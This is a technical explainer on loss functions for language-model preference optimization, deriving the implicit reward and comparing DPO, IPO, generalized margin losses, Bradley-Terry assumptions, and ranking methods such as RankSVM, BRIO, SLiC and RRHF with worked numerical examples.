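# Ranking, contrastive and prospect-theory losses in language-model preference optimization

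## Preference data, model probabilities and the score a loss acts on

Preference optimization is a late stage of language-model training in which developers adjust the model toward responses that people, or models standing in for them, judge to be better. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, it continues to learn next-token prediction on text closer to its intended use, mostly instructions with suitable answers. Developers use feedback on the quality of responses only after these two stages.

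A loss function turns the model's outputs and the feedback into one number, which an optimizer lowers by making small changes to the model's parameters. Researchers borrowed most of the loss functions for the feedback stage from the statistics of paired comparison and ranking, from search engines, from noise-contrastive estimation (fitting a probability model by training it to tell real samples from noise) and from prospect theory, an account in behavioural economics of how people value gains and losses. Although these fields have little in common, nearly all the borrowed losses act on the same quantity when applied to language models, which measures how far the model's probability for a response has moved from its value before this stage.

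### From tokens to the probability of a response

Given a prompt and the beginning of a response, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The policy, written π, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Logarithms are natural, so log-probabilities are measured in nats. A 40-token response with a log-probability of −60 nats averages −1.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for a typical token. The whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Probabilities this small are normal for text, and they are informative only when compared with each other.

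A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and each term is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones regardless of quality. Some methods correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) notes that this often makes training more stable, but that the result is no longer strictly a probability. The derivation below needs actual probabilities, so it uses the undivided sum.

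Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log π(y|x), averaged over example responses, which raises the probability of each token in each example. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-by-token update with preference training, which works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid. The fine-tuning loss includes no bad responses. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the good examples must lower the probability of other responses, but the data don't specify which ones.

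Developers then use two copies of the fine-tuned model. They keep training one, the policy, and freeze the other as the reference model, π_ref, to measure how far the policy drifts from it.

### The forms feedback takes

Most methods in this field expect preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Annotators often give finer ratings. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle, and an early eight-point scale without ties. The developers who used the eight-point scale reduced its ratings to binary labels before training.

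A rating gives a single response a number, say from 1 to 5. Developers can later turn ratings into pairs. With UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by a model, they paired the best-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Rankings order several responses at once. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *LiPO* that this spreads the effort of reading the prompt over many judgments. In their experiments, they sampled eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned model and used a second, larger model to rank them. For each pair, the larger model estimated the probability that one response beats the other. Each response's label was its average probability of winning across the list.

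The cheapest signal to collect is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such data are more abundant than pairwise comparisons and faster to collect, since the user of a deployed system sees only one answer.

Converting preference data from a richer form to a poorer one is easy but loses information. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists labelled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), which any method that keeps only the order treats as identical. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction for pairs, between labels for which response is better and labels for how much better it is. Pairs can also be converted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues split n pairs into 2n single examples, labelling chosen responses desirable and rejected ones undesirable. But a chosen response is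 only better than the alternative shown with it, as Lambert stresses, and both responses in a pair may be correct or both wrong. The split therefore labels a decent answer undesirable if it lost to an excellent one.

### From a reward to a score

One way to use feedback is to fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts a number r(x, y) for how good a response is, and then to train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward. Maximizing the reward alone goes wrong, because the reward model is only a proxy and the policy can gain reward at the expense of, for example, grammatical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt the objective is

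maximize over π: average of r(x, y) under π, minus β × KL(π‖π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it is the average of the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. Both of its terms are averages under π, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

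log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of this definition gives log π_ref + r/β = log π_opt + log Z(x). Substituting that into the expression to be minimized leaves

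KL(π‖π_opt) − log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum. Ethayarajh and colleagues credit the formula to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Peng and colleagues (2019), so it predates its use with preference pairs.

The formula is of little direct use for finding the policy. Z(x) runs over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10¹⁸⁸ texts of forty tokens alone. Solved for the reward, however, it becomes

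r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right contains only probabilities that two language models can compute for any given response. Its value for whatever policy is in training is the implicit reward, and it is the score that most of the losses act on:

s(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) based its method, DPO, on this step. DPO fits the score directly to preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) helps interpret the score by defining the reward induced by a policy as the reward for which that policy would be optimal. Every policy has an induced reward, even a badly trained one. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every response scores exactly zero.

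The score omits the term β log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt. At the optimum, score differences between responses to the same prompt equal reward differences, but the scores themselves may not equal the rewards, and a score of 0.4 on one prompt may correspond to a different reward from 0.4 on another. The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, whereas a real network has limited capacity and learns from limited data. During training, the score measures how much more or less likely the policy has become to produce a response, and whether this tracks quality depends on the feedback and the loss.

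### Four responses to one prompt

Later sections reuse the following invented example. One prompt has four candidate responses, and an annotator or reward model has assigned each a quality between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the scores are as follows.

| Response | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Log-ratio | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −60 | −58 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
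| B | 25 | −45 | −49 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 30 | −54 | −54 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 50 | −96 | −90 | −6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The policy is now about 55 times more likely than the frozen reference model to produce B and about seven times less likely to produce A. The scores rank B first, then C, A and D, but A should be first. If quality is the reward, A's score at the optimum would be 0.3 above B's, which at β = 0.1 means a log-ratio 3 nats higher. A's log-ratio is now 6 nats lower than B's, so training has to raise it by 9 nats relative to B's.

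The order also depends on the choice of score. The raw log-probabilities give B, C, A, D, the same order as the log-ratios. The average log-probabilities per token are −1.5 for A, −1.8 for B and C, and −1.92 for D, which puts A first without any training. Other numbers could easily have given different orders.

### One shape for many losses

Liu and colleagues write the common form of these losses by analogy with search, treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Each loss is a function l(ψ, s) of two lists, the labels ψ from the feedback and the scores s from the policy, averaged over prompts. The methods differ mostly in the function l and in how much of each list it uses.

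A pointwise loss is computed for each response separately. One example is the squared error between label and score, which for the four responses, with quality as the label, sums to 1.21 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 1.99. A pairwise loss takes two responses and depends on the difference between their scores. A listwise loss takes the whole list, so the penalty on any one response can depend on the scores of all the others.

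The missing term β log Z(x) cancels in a pairwise loss, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the pairwise differences unchanged, but it does not cancel in a pointwise loss. In the example, adding 0.625 to all four scores cuts the squared error from 1.99 to about 0.43, although the responses remain in the same wrong order. A pointwise method can therefore achieve much of its reduction in loss by shifting all the scores together, and its designers have to decide what the overall level of the scores should be. Designers who have only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data cannot avoid this problem by switching to pairs.

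Other attempts at unification use much the same score. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a framework named UNA, which fits the implicit reward to pairs, binary marks and numerical scores alike. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) bases KTO, the method built on prospect theory, and two further methods for unpaired data on the same log-ratio. SimPO and ORPO, both listed by Gorbatovski and colleagues, are exceptions. SimPO leaves out the reference model and scores a response by its length-averaged log-probability, while ORPO replaces the log-ratio with the log-odds log(π/(1 − π)). Both still compare the score of a chosen response with that of a rejected one.

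The analogy with search is weak in one respect. A search engine ranks existing documents and can raise one document's score without changing the others. A policy's score for a response is tied to its probability of writing that response, and the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. Lowering D's probability therefore frees probability for other responses, but l(ψ, s) does not determine whether it goes to A or to text that no annotator has seen.

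### Measuring the result

Because the loss covers only responses in the training data, researchers also evaluate the responses that the trained policy writes to new prompts. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. The judge may be a person but is more often a language model. Ethayarajh and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each trained model's answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness against the answers that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. A win rate of 50% in that comparison means parity with the targets, many of which people had written. A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, and judges have biases. Liu and colleagues used the same model to label their training lists and to select the best checkpoint of each run, and they evaluated the results in three ways.

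Each borrowed loss raises three questions. What did researchers in its original field assume about the items, the scores and the people making the comparisons? What did the researchers who applied it to language models change? Does removing only the borrowed ingredient eliminate the gain?

The last of these questions is the hardest to answer from papers that introduce new losses, because they tend to change several things at once. The original ORPO uses a different score from DPO, has no β, and combines supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization in one step. A higher win rate for either method would not show which of these differences caused it.

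## Paired comparisons: from the Bradley-Terry model to DPO

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. Judges disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, and few experiments cover every pair equally, so a plain count of wins can mislead. Bradley and Terry gave each item i a positive strength uᵢ and set

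P(i beats j) = uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where rᵢ = log uᵢ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. An item with twice the strength of another wins two comparisons in three. Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the same formula in 1929, when he rated chess players from tournaments in which some had played more games than others. R. Duncan Luce extended it in 1959 to choices from larger sets, where the chance of picking an option is proportional to its strength. Luce's rule makes the odds between two options independent of whatever else is on offer, which can cause serious trouble when annotators compare more than two responses, as *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues.

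The Bradley-Terry model suits a small number of items that are compared often. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of a public arena that ranks chatbots by human votes. It had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. This is far more than the minimum for estimating N scores from random pairings, which is on the order of N log N comparisons. The ranking also doesn't require predicting scores for chatbots that have not yet been compared.

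Researchers who train reward models apply the Bradley-Terry formula to responses instead of players. Christiano and colleagues justified this in 2017 with Luce's rule, and later work on language models mostly adopted it without further argument.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Suppose annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward as the log-strength:

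P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

*Direct Preference Optimization* replaces both rewards with the earlier formula for the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [β log(π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) + β log Z(x)]

Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so β log Z(x) appears once with each sign and cancels. Only log-ratios remain. With the policy in training in place of π_opt, the difference becomes the margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's:

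m = s(x, y_chosen) − s(x, y_rejected)

Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss, −log σ(m), averaged over the preference pairs. Its gradient for one pair is

−β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y_chosen|x) − ∇ log π(y_rejected|x)]

A training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on this update, σ(−m), is large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order.

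In the running example, response A is chosen over response B. Their scores are −0.2 and 0.4, so the margin is −0.6. The policy gives A a 35% chance of beating B, the loss is about 1.04, and the weight is about 0.65. At the start of training, when every score was zero, the loss was 0.69 and the weight was 0.5. The pair B and D, which the policy already orders correctly with a margin of 1, has a weight of only 0.27.

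With quality as the reward, A's optimal lead over B is 0.3, which means that annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose A about 57% of the time. Over many annotators, the training steps from votes for A and votes for B cancel exactly when the margin reaches 0.3. If there is only a single vote, for A, there are no opposing steps to limit the margin at 0.3 or any other value.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and under mild conditions each such family of rewards contains one that is exactly β times a log-ratio. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, and matched or exceeded it in summarization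 and single-turn dialogue. A version of DPO without the weight σ(−m) produced degenerate text. This result supports giving less weight to pairs that the policy already orders well, but it isn't evidence for the logistic curve in particular, since many other functions also flatten out.

### What the formula assumes about annotators

Sun and colleagues list the conditions that must hold for preference labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model. First, every response has one fixed utility. Second, each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and always chooses the response with the higher perceived utility. Third, the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, as it does when the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution.

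Of these assumptions, the shared utility is the most doubtful for text. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to rankings have the same likelihood as the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians use for survival times. Here, the hazard at level u is the rate at which a response's utility equals u, given that it is at least u. The model requires the ratio of two responses' hazards to be the same at every level, so one response must be at least as likely as the other to exceed any given utility. Polarizing text violates this. Suppose half the annotators rate a response 5 and half rate it 1, while everyone rates a second response 3 and a third 4. The polarizing response wins half its comparisons against each of the others, so to match these results the model has to give all three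 the same score. Yet annotators always prefer the third response to the second. Nagpal's argument rests on the equivalence alone, and the paper does not measure how often real preference data violate the assumption.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so the preferences it represents must be transitive. It also imposes a stronger condition, that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C about 69% of the time. A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The model's best fit to these preferences gives every pair a probability of 50%.

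The choice of logistic noise matters much less. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model with Gaussian noise, and after rescaling, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic form to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a framework in which a response's quality is a probability distribution. The assumption that the noise has the same spread for every prompt is more questionable, since annotators presumably agree more about arithmetic than about poetry.

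### Responses that appear in one comparison

In alignment data, each response typically appears in only one pair, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, far below the N log N minimum. If each response had its own free parameter, maximum likelihood would send every winner's score to plus infinity and every loser's to minus infinity.

Sports statisticians had a similar problem with teams that had played few matches, and Springall solved it in 1973 by predicting a team's strength from its features. A reward model similarly predicts a response's score from an embedding, a numerical representation of the text. DPO relies on the language model's own weights, which all responses share. In both cases, one comparison also affects the scores of responses similar to the two compared.

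Sun and colleagues prove that, for a neural network that maps fixed embeddings to rewards, the predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, and so do the reward differences. The result requires a smooth true reward, a sparse network trained close to its optimum, and few pairs with preference probabilities near 0 or 1, where small errors in probability correspond to large errors in reward. The guaranteed convergence is also very slow. Apart from logarithmic terms, the error bound shrinks as n to the power −k/(k + d), where n is the number of comparisons, k reflects the smoothness of the reward and d is the dimension of the embedding. With k = 4 and d = 2,000, a thousand times more data would reduce this factor by about 1.4%. The theorem therefore justifies the method in principle but offers little reassurance at realistic sizes. It also covers a separate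 reward model, whereas DPO changes the whole language model.

Sun and colleagues also argue that accurate probabilities are unnecessary. Someone who generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the order of the rewards, so any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same choice. They call preserving this order "order consistency" and measure it by how often the reward model's ordering agrees with the annotation. They prove that high agreement with noisy labels implies agreement with the true order, but the bound is weak. Under one choice of the constants, a model that matches 99.5% of the labels is guaranteed to match only about 70% of the true order. The bound also requires annotators to be right more than 90% of the time on almost all pairs.

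If a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, an ordinary classifier may be enough. Sun and colleagues split every pair into two single examples, labelled "won" and "lost", train a classifier on them, and use its log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates the chance that a response is preferred to a randomly chosen one, whereas the Bradley-Terry model estimates the chance that it is preferred to a particular one.

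Experiments compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. A stronger reward model labeled the pairs in place of annotators, with between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the stronger model scored the pick. The classifiers generally did better, including at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

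The simulated annotators made errors according to a logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry noise assumption was true by construction up to a scale factor. The Bradley-Terry model still did worse than the classifier once labels became noisy. A wrong assumption about annotator errors cannot explain this gap, so it must come from how well each method learns from limited data. No policy was trained in these runs, so they do not show whether DPO would also benefit from replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a classifier.

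Reward models also learned more from comparisons between responses to different prompts, especially when the responses to any one prompt were similar in quality. Similar responses are hard to label. If utilities for a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution, annotators get about 67% of pairs right when the spread, in units of their noise, is 1, and about 78% when it is 2. Pairing across prompts widens the spread. This result does not carry over to DPO, which is practical because the β log Z(x) terms cancel when both responses share a prompt. With different prompts, β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain in the margin.

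### Unanimous labels and the squared loss

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of objectives in which the policy maximizes the average of Ψ(p) minus a coefficient times its KL divergence from the reference model. Here p is the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to one from the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model both correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

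This function has no upper limit. Raising a response's win probability from 98% to 99% increases it about as much as raising the probability from 50% to 67%. If annotators always prefer y to y′, the reward difference under the model is infinite. The optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on the pair.

Small samples of annotators are often unanimous, even though annotators as a whole rarely are. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Most pairs in alignment data have only one label, which is trivially unanimous, so the extreme case that Azar and colleagues describe is the usual one in recorded preferences.

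Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from a separate reward model overfits less because developers regularize that model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that would fit the labels perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Zhang (2026) offers related evidence in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Iterative versions of DPO, which collect new labels during training, tend to beat the offline version, and in Zhang's controlled experiments a key reason was the explicit preference model that the iterative procedure adds. Zhang's own method trains such a model first and then fits the policy to its probabilities. This gives a tighter generalization bound than DPO with yes-or-no labels because the variance is lower. Labels strictly between 0 and 1 also have a finite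 optimum, which for a label of 0.8 is a margin of 1.39.

The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose is to set Ψ(p) = p, which is bounded. They call the result identity preference optimization, or IPO. Let h be the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so that the DPO margin is βh. Counting each pair in both orders, with label 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, gives

(h − 1/β)² + (−h − 0)² = 2(h − 1/(2β))² + constant

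IPO therefore minimizes (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5 nats. For A and B, h is −6, so training has to raise A's log-ratio by 11 nats relative to B's to reach the target, and increasing the gap further raises the loss.

For a pair of responses considered alone, the two losses settle at very different distances when a fraction p of annotators prefer the first response (β = 0.1 for both):

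| p | DPO, log-ratio difference in nats | IPO, log-ratio difference in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 5 |

A difference of 46 nats corresponds to a factor of about 10²⁰ in relative probability. But these are optima, and training may stop long before reaching them. DPO's weight at a margin of 5 is under 0.01, so progress becomes very slow, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping also limits the damage. Their evidence comes from experiments on small bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed actions. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO tended to overfit in these experiments and that IPO could avoid it.

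IPO drops the logistic assumption but still ranks responses by a single number, their average chance of beating a response drawn from the data, so the survey goes too far in calling it free of any preference model. Unlike a Bradley-Terry strength, this average depends on the other responses in the dataset, so the same response scores higher among poor answers than among good ones.

### Other functions of the margin

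If a squared loss can replace the logistic one, other losses might as well. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats each preference pair as a binary classification problem. The aim is to get the sign of the margin m right, but the number of wrong signs is hard to minimize directly, so the method minimizes a smoother function f(m), which must slope downward at zero. Classification textbooks contain many candidates, three of which had already been used for preference optimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC.

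The table gives the loss for the pair A and B, whose margin is −0.6, and the slope of the loss at margins of −0.6 and 3. A negative slope means that training increases the margin.

| f(m) | Used in | Loss at −0.6 | Slope at −0.6 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | DPO | 1.04 | −0.65 | −0.05 |
| Squared, (m − 1)² | IPO | 2.56 | −3.2 | 4 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | SLiC | 1.6 | −1 | 0 |
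| Truncated squared, max(0, 1 − m)² | none | 2.56 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Exponential, e⁻ᵐ | none | 1.82 | −1.82 | −0.05 |
| Savage, 1/(1 + eᵐ)² | none | 0.42 | −0.30 | −0.004 |

(Tang and colleagues put IPO's target at m = 1, where the formula of Azar and colleagues has m = 1/2. The difference amounts to a change of β.)

Near the reference model all the smooth losses behave alike. A second-order expansion around h = 0 gives

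f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h²

The middle term favours the chosen response, and the last one penalizes distance from the reference model. The ratio of f″(0) to f′(0) has half the magnitude for the logistic loss that it has for the squared loss, so DPO at the start of training acts like IPO with half the β. Far from the reference model, the tail of each loss determines its effect. The squared loss pulls the margin back, the hinge and truncated squared losses stop pushing, and the other three keep pushing with decreasing force.

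The expansion contains a squared penalty on responses from the dataset, whereas the original objective contained a KL divergence, whose gradient Tang and colleagues show to be equal to that of a squared penalty on responses drawn from the policy. The policy can therefore keep the dataset penalty small while drifting on texts that the dataset does not cover. In a summarization experiment with the squared loss, the penalty on the dataset ranged from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30. The two moved together near the reference model but not further away. The probabilities of responses in the dataset can also drift together. Lowering the log-probabilities of A and B by 5 nats each changes neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss, because both constrain only the ratio of the two probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance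 Sampling* (2023) points out.

Tang and colleagues then trained summarization models with all six losses over a range of β and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. The curves looked much the same for all six losses, with similar peaks at similar KL divergences. The best β was around 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and mostly around 10 for the others. In a second evaluation, a prompted language model compared 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

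This is direct evidence against attributing DPO's performance to the logistic curve. However, it comes from one task, and it doesn't support the claim that IPO is better either. When each method uses a suitable β, the overfitting that Azar and colleagues describe is hard to see in the win rates.

### Choice theory without the logistic curve

Tang and colleagues dropped the theory of human choice and kept the classification loss. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, try to keep both. They start from axioms about choice that are weaker than Bradley and Terry's and that allow annotators to abstain, so that the chances of choosing y and of choosing y′ may add up to less than one. From these they derive

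P(y beats y′) = F(u(x, y) − u(x, y′))

where u is a utility and F is any strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1 that satisfies F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. The logistic function is one example. The normalizing term still cancels, because the formula contains only a difference.

The other ingredient is Leonard Savage's 1971 theory of proper losses. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the true probability. DPO's −log p is proper, and combining it with the logistic choice function F gives the familiar loss on the margin. The main theorem in *DPO Unchained* is that for any loss that falls steadily as the margin grows and any increasing choice function, there is a proper loss that connects them. The margin loss and the choice function together fix the proper loss's penalty for one outcome of the comparison, and the penalty for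 the opposite outcome follows from properness.

Zhou and colleagues do not require the loss to be convex, although Tang and colleagues built convexity into their family. Tang and colleagues' own list includes an exception, the Savage loss, which levels off at 1 for badly ordered pairs and so cannot be convex. It did about as well as the other losses. Zhou and colleagues do require the loss to keep falling, which rules out IPO's parabola because it rises again past the target.

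To test a non-convex loss, Zhou and colleagues modified the exponential loss so that it levels off for badly ordered pairs, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model with each version. A language-model judge preferred the model trained with the modified loss in 54.5%, 53.0% and 44.6% of comparisons for three settings of the loss's parameter. These figures are averages over two runs, and the comparison is with the exponential loss, not DPO. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a toy, and it shows little more than that training with a non-convex loss is feasible.

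Under the theorem, a loss can be compatible with a choice model even if training does not recover the annotators' probabilities. Suppose annotators follow Thurstone's Gaussian curve and prefer y to y′ 80% of the time. Training with the logistic loss still settles at a margin of 1.39, which ranks the two answers correctly but corresponds to a probability of 92% on the Gaussian curve. The correct ranking is enough for order consistency as Sun and colleagues define it, but using the implicit reward to measure how strongly people prefer one answer requires the correct curve.

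The Bradley-Terry model is therefore not essential to DPO in the way the original derivation suggests. DPO does need a single number for each response and a loss that depends on the difference between two such numbers for the same prompt, so that Z(x) cancels. All the replacements for Bradley-Terry keep these features, so they have the same difficulty with polarized annotators and cyclic majority preferences. Tang and colleagues trace this difficulty to maximizing a reward at all, which presupposes that responses have a total order. Where they do not, Tang and colleagues suggest looking instead for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses no rival policy beats on average.

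## Margin losses: from ranking support vector machines to SLiC and RRHF

Tang and colleagues tested the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), as one function of the DPO margin m. This loss came to language models from search engines. The first language-model methods to use it did not score responses by log-ratios, and for some pairs the choice of score matters more than the shape of the loss.

Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, trained a search engine on its own logs. A click shows that a page looked more promising than the pages the user passed over, not that it is relevant. In one set of logs, the average rank of clicked links was almost the same for three retrieval methods of clearly different quality. Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons between pages. A user who clicks the first, third and seventh links has probably judged the third better than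 the second, and the seventh better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth.

The ranker gives document d a score s(q, d) = w · φ(q, d) for query q, where φ lists features such as the number of words the two share and w holds the learned weights. Finding the weights that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order is computationally intractable, so the ranking support vector machine (RankSVM) solves an easier problem:

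minimize ½‖w‖² + C × sum over pairs of max(0, 1 − [s(q, d_better) − s(q, d_worse)])

A pair adds nothing to the sum once the better document's score is at least 1 higher. Without that margin, w = 0 would give every document the same score and zero loss. The penalty on ‖w‖² stops the ranker from reaching the margin simply by scaling up all its weights, and C sets the balance between the penalty and the sum. After training on a couple of hundred examples, the ranker gave a particular group of users better results than Google did.

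### Ordering candidate summaries

Two decades later, summarization researchers applied the same idea to the probabilities of generated text. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) first checked whether BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on news summaries, assigns higher probabilities to better summaries. For each article, they used ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a human-written summary, to pick the best and worst of BART's candidates. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability only 54.8% of the time. This is unsurprising, since supervised fine-tuning never compares two imperfect summaries.

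BRIO sorts a list of candidates from best to worst and adds up, over every pair i < j,

max(0, (j − i)λ − [f(Sᵢ) − f(Sⱼ)])

where f(S) is the log-probability of summary S divided by a power of its length. The required lead grows with the distance between the two ranks. Combined with the usual supervised loss, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 79.6% and ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the measure, from 44.3 to 47.8.

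The benefit also showed in beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable finished one. Widening the search from 4 to 100 partial texts lowered BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.3 to 42.8, because the search found texts that were more probable but worse. The same change raised BRIO's score slightly, from 47.8 to 48.2. The ordering was still far from accurate, as the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE across a model's own candidates rose only from 0.05 to 0.18.

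*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simpler version, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). It samples pairs from the model's candidates, orders each pair by similarity to the human-written text, and applies a hinge with a fixed margin to the raw log-probabilities. This loss gave a relative ROUGE gain of 4.3%, against 3.5% to 3.6% for three alternatives, including BRIO's loss. Leaving out beam search's length correction lowered ROUGE by about 5% before SLiC training but made almost no difference afterward.

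### Two losses for human preferences

In both methods, similarity to a human-written text determined which candidate was better. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced it with human preference. Their loss for one pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y_chosen|x) + log π(y_rejected|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x)

The score is the raw log-probability, and the margin δ is 1. The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, weighted by λ, on either the human-written summary or the model's best-ranked candidate. This term keeps the policy close to its starting point, as the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning, but without a frozen copy of the model in memory.

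Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, use several responses per prompt, each with a reward rᵢ from people or a reward model. The score is the average log-probability per token, pᵢ = log π(yᵢ|x)/|yᵢ|, where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens, and the loss is

sum over pairs with rᵢ < rⱼ of max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ), minus log π(y_best|x)

RRHF's ranking loss has no margin because Yuan and colleagues obtained good results without one and wanted to avoid tuning it. A policy that gave every response the same average log-probability would therefore have zero ranking loss. The margin of 1 in RankSVM excludes this degenerate solution. In RRHF, the supervised term works against it by raising the probability of the best response.

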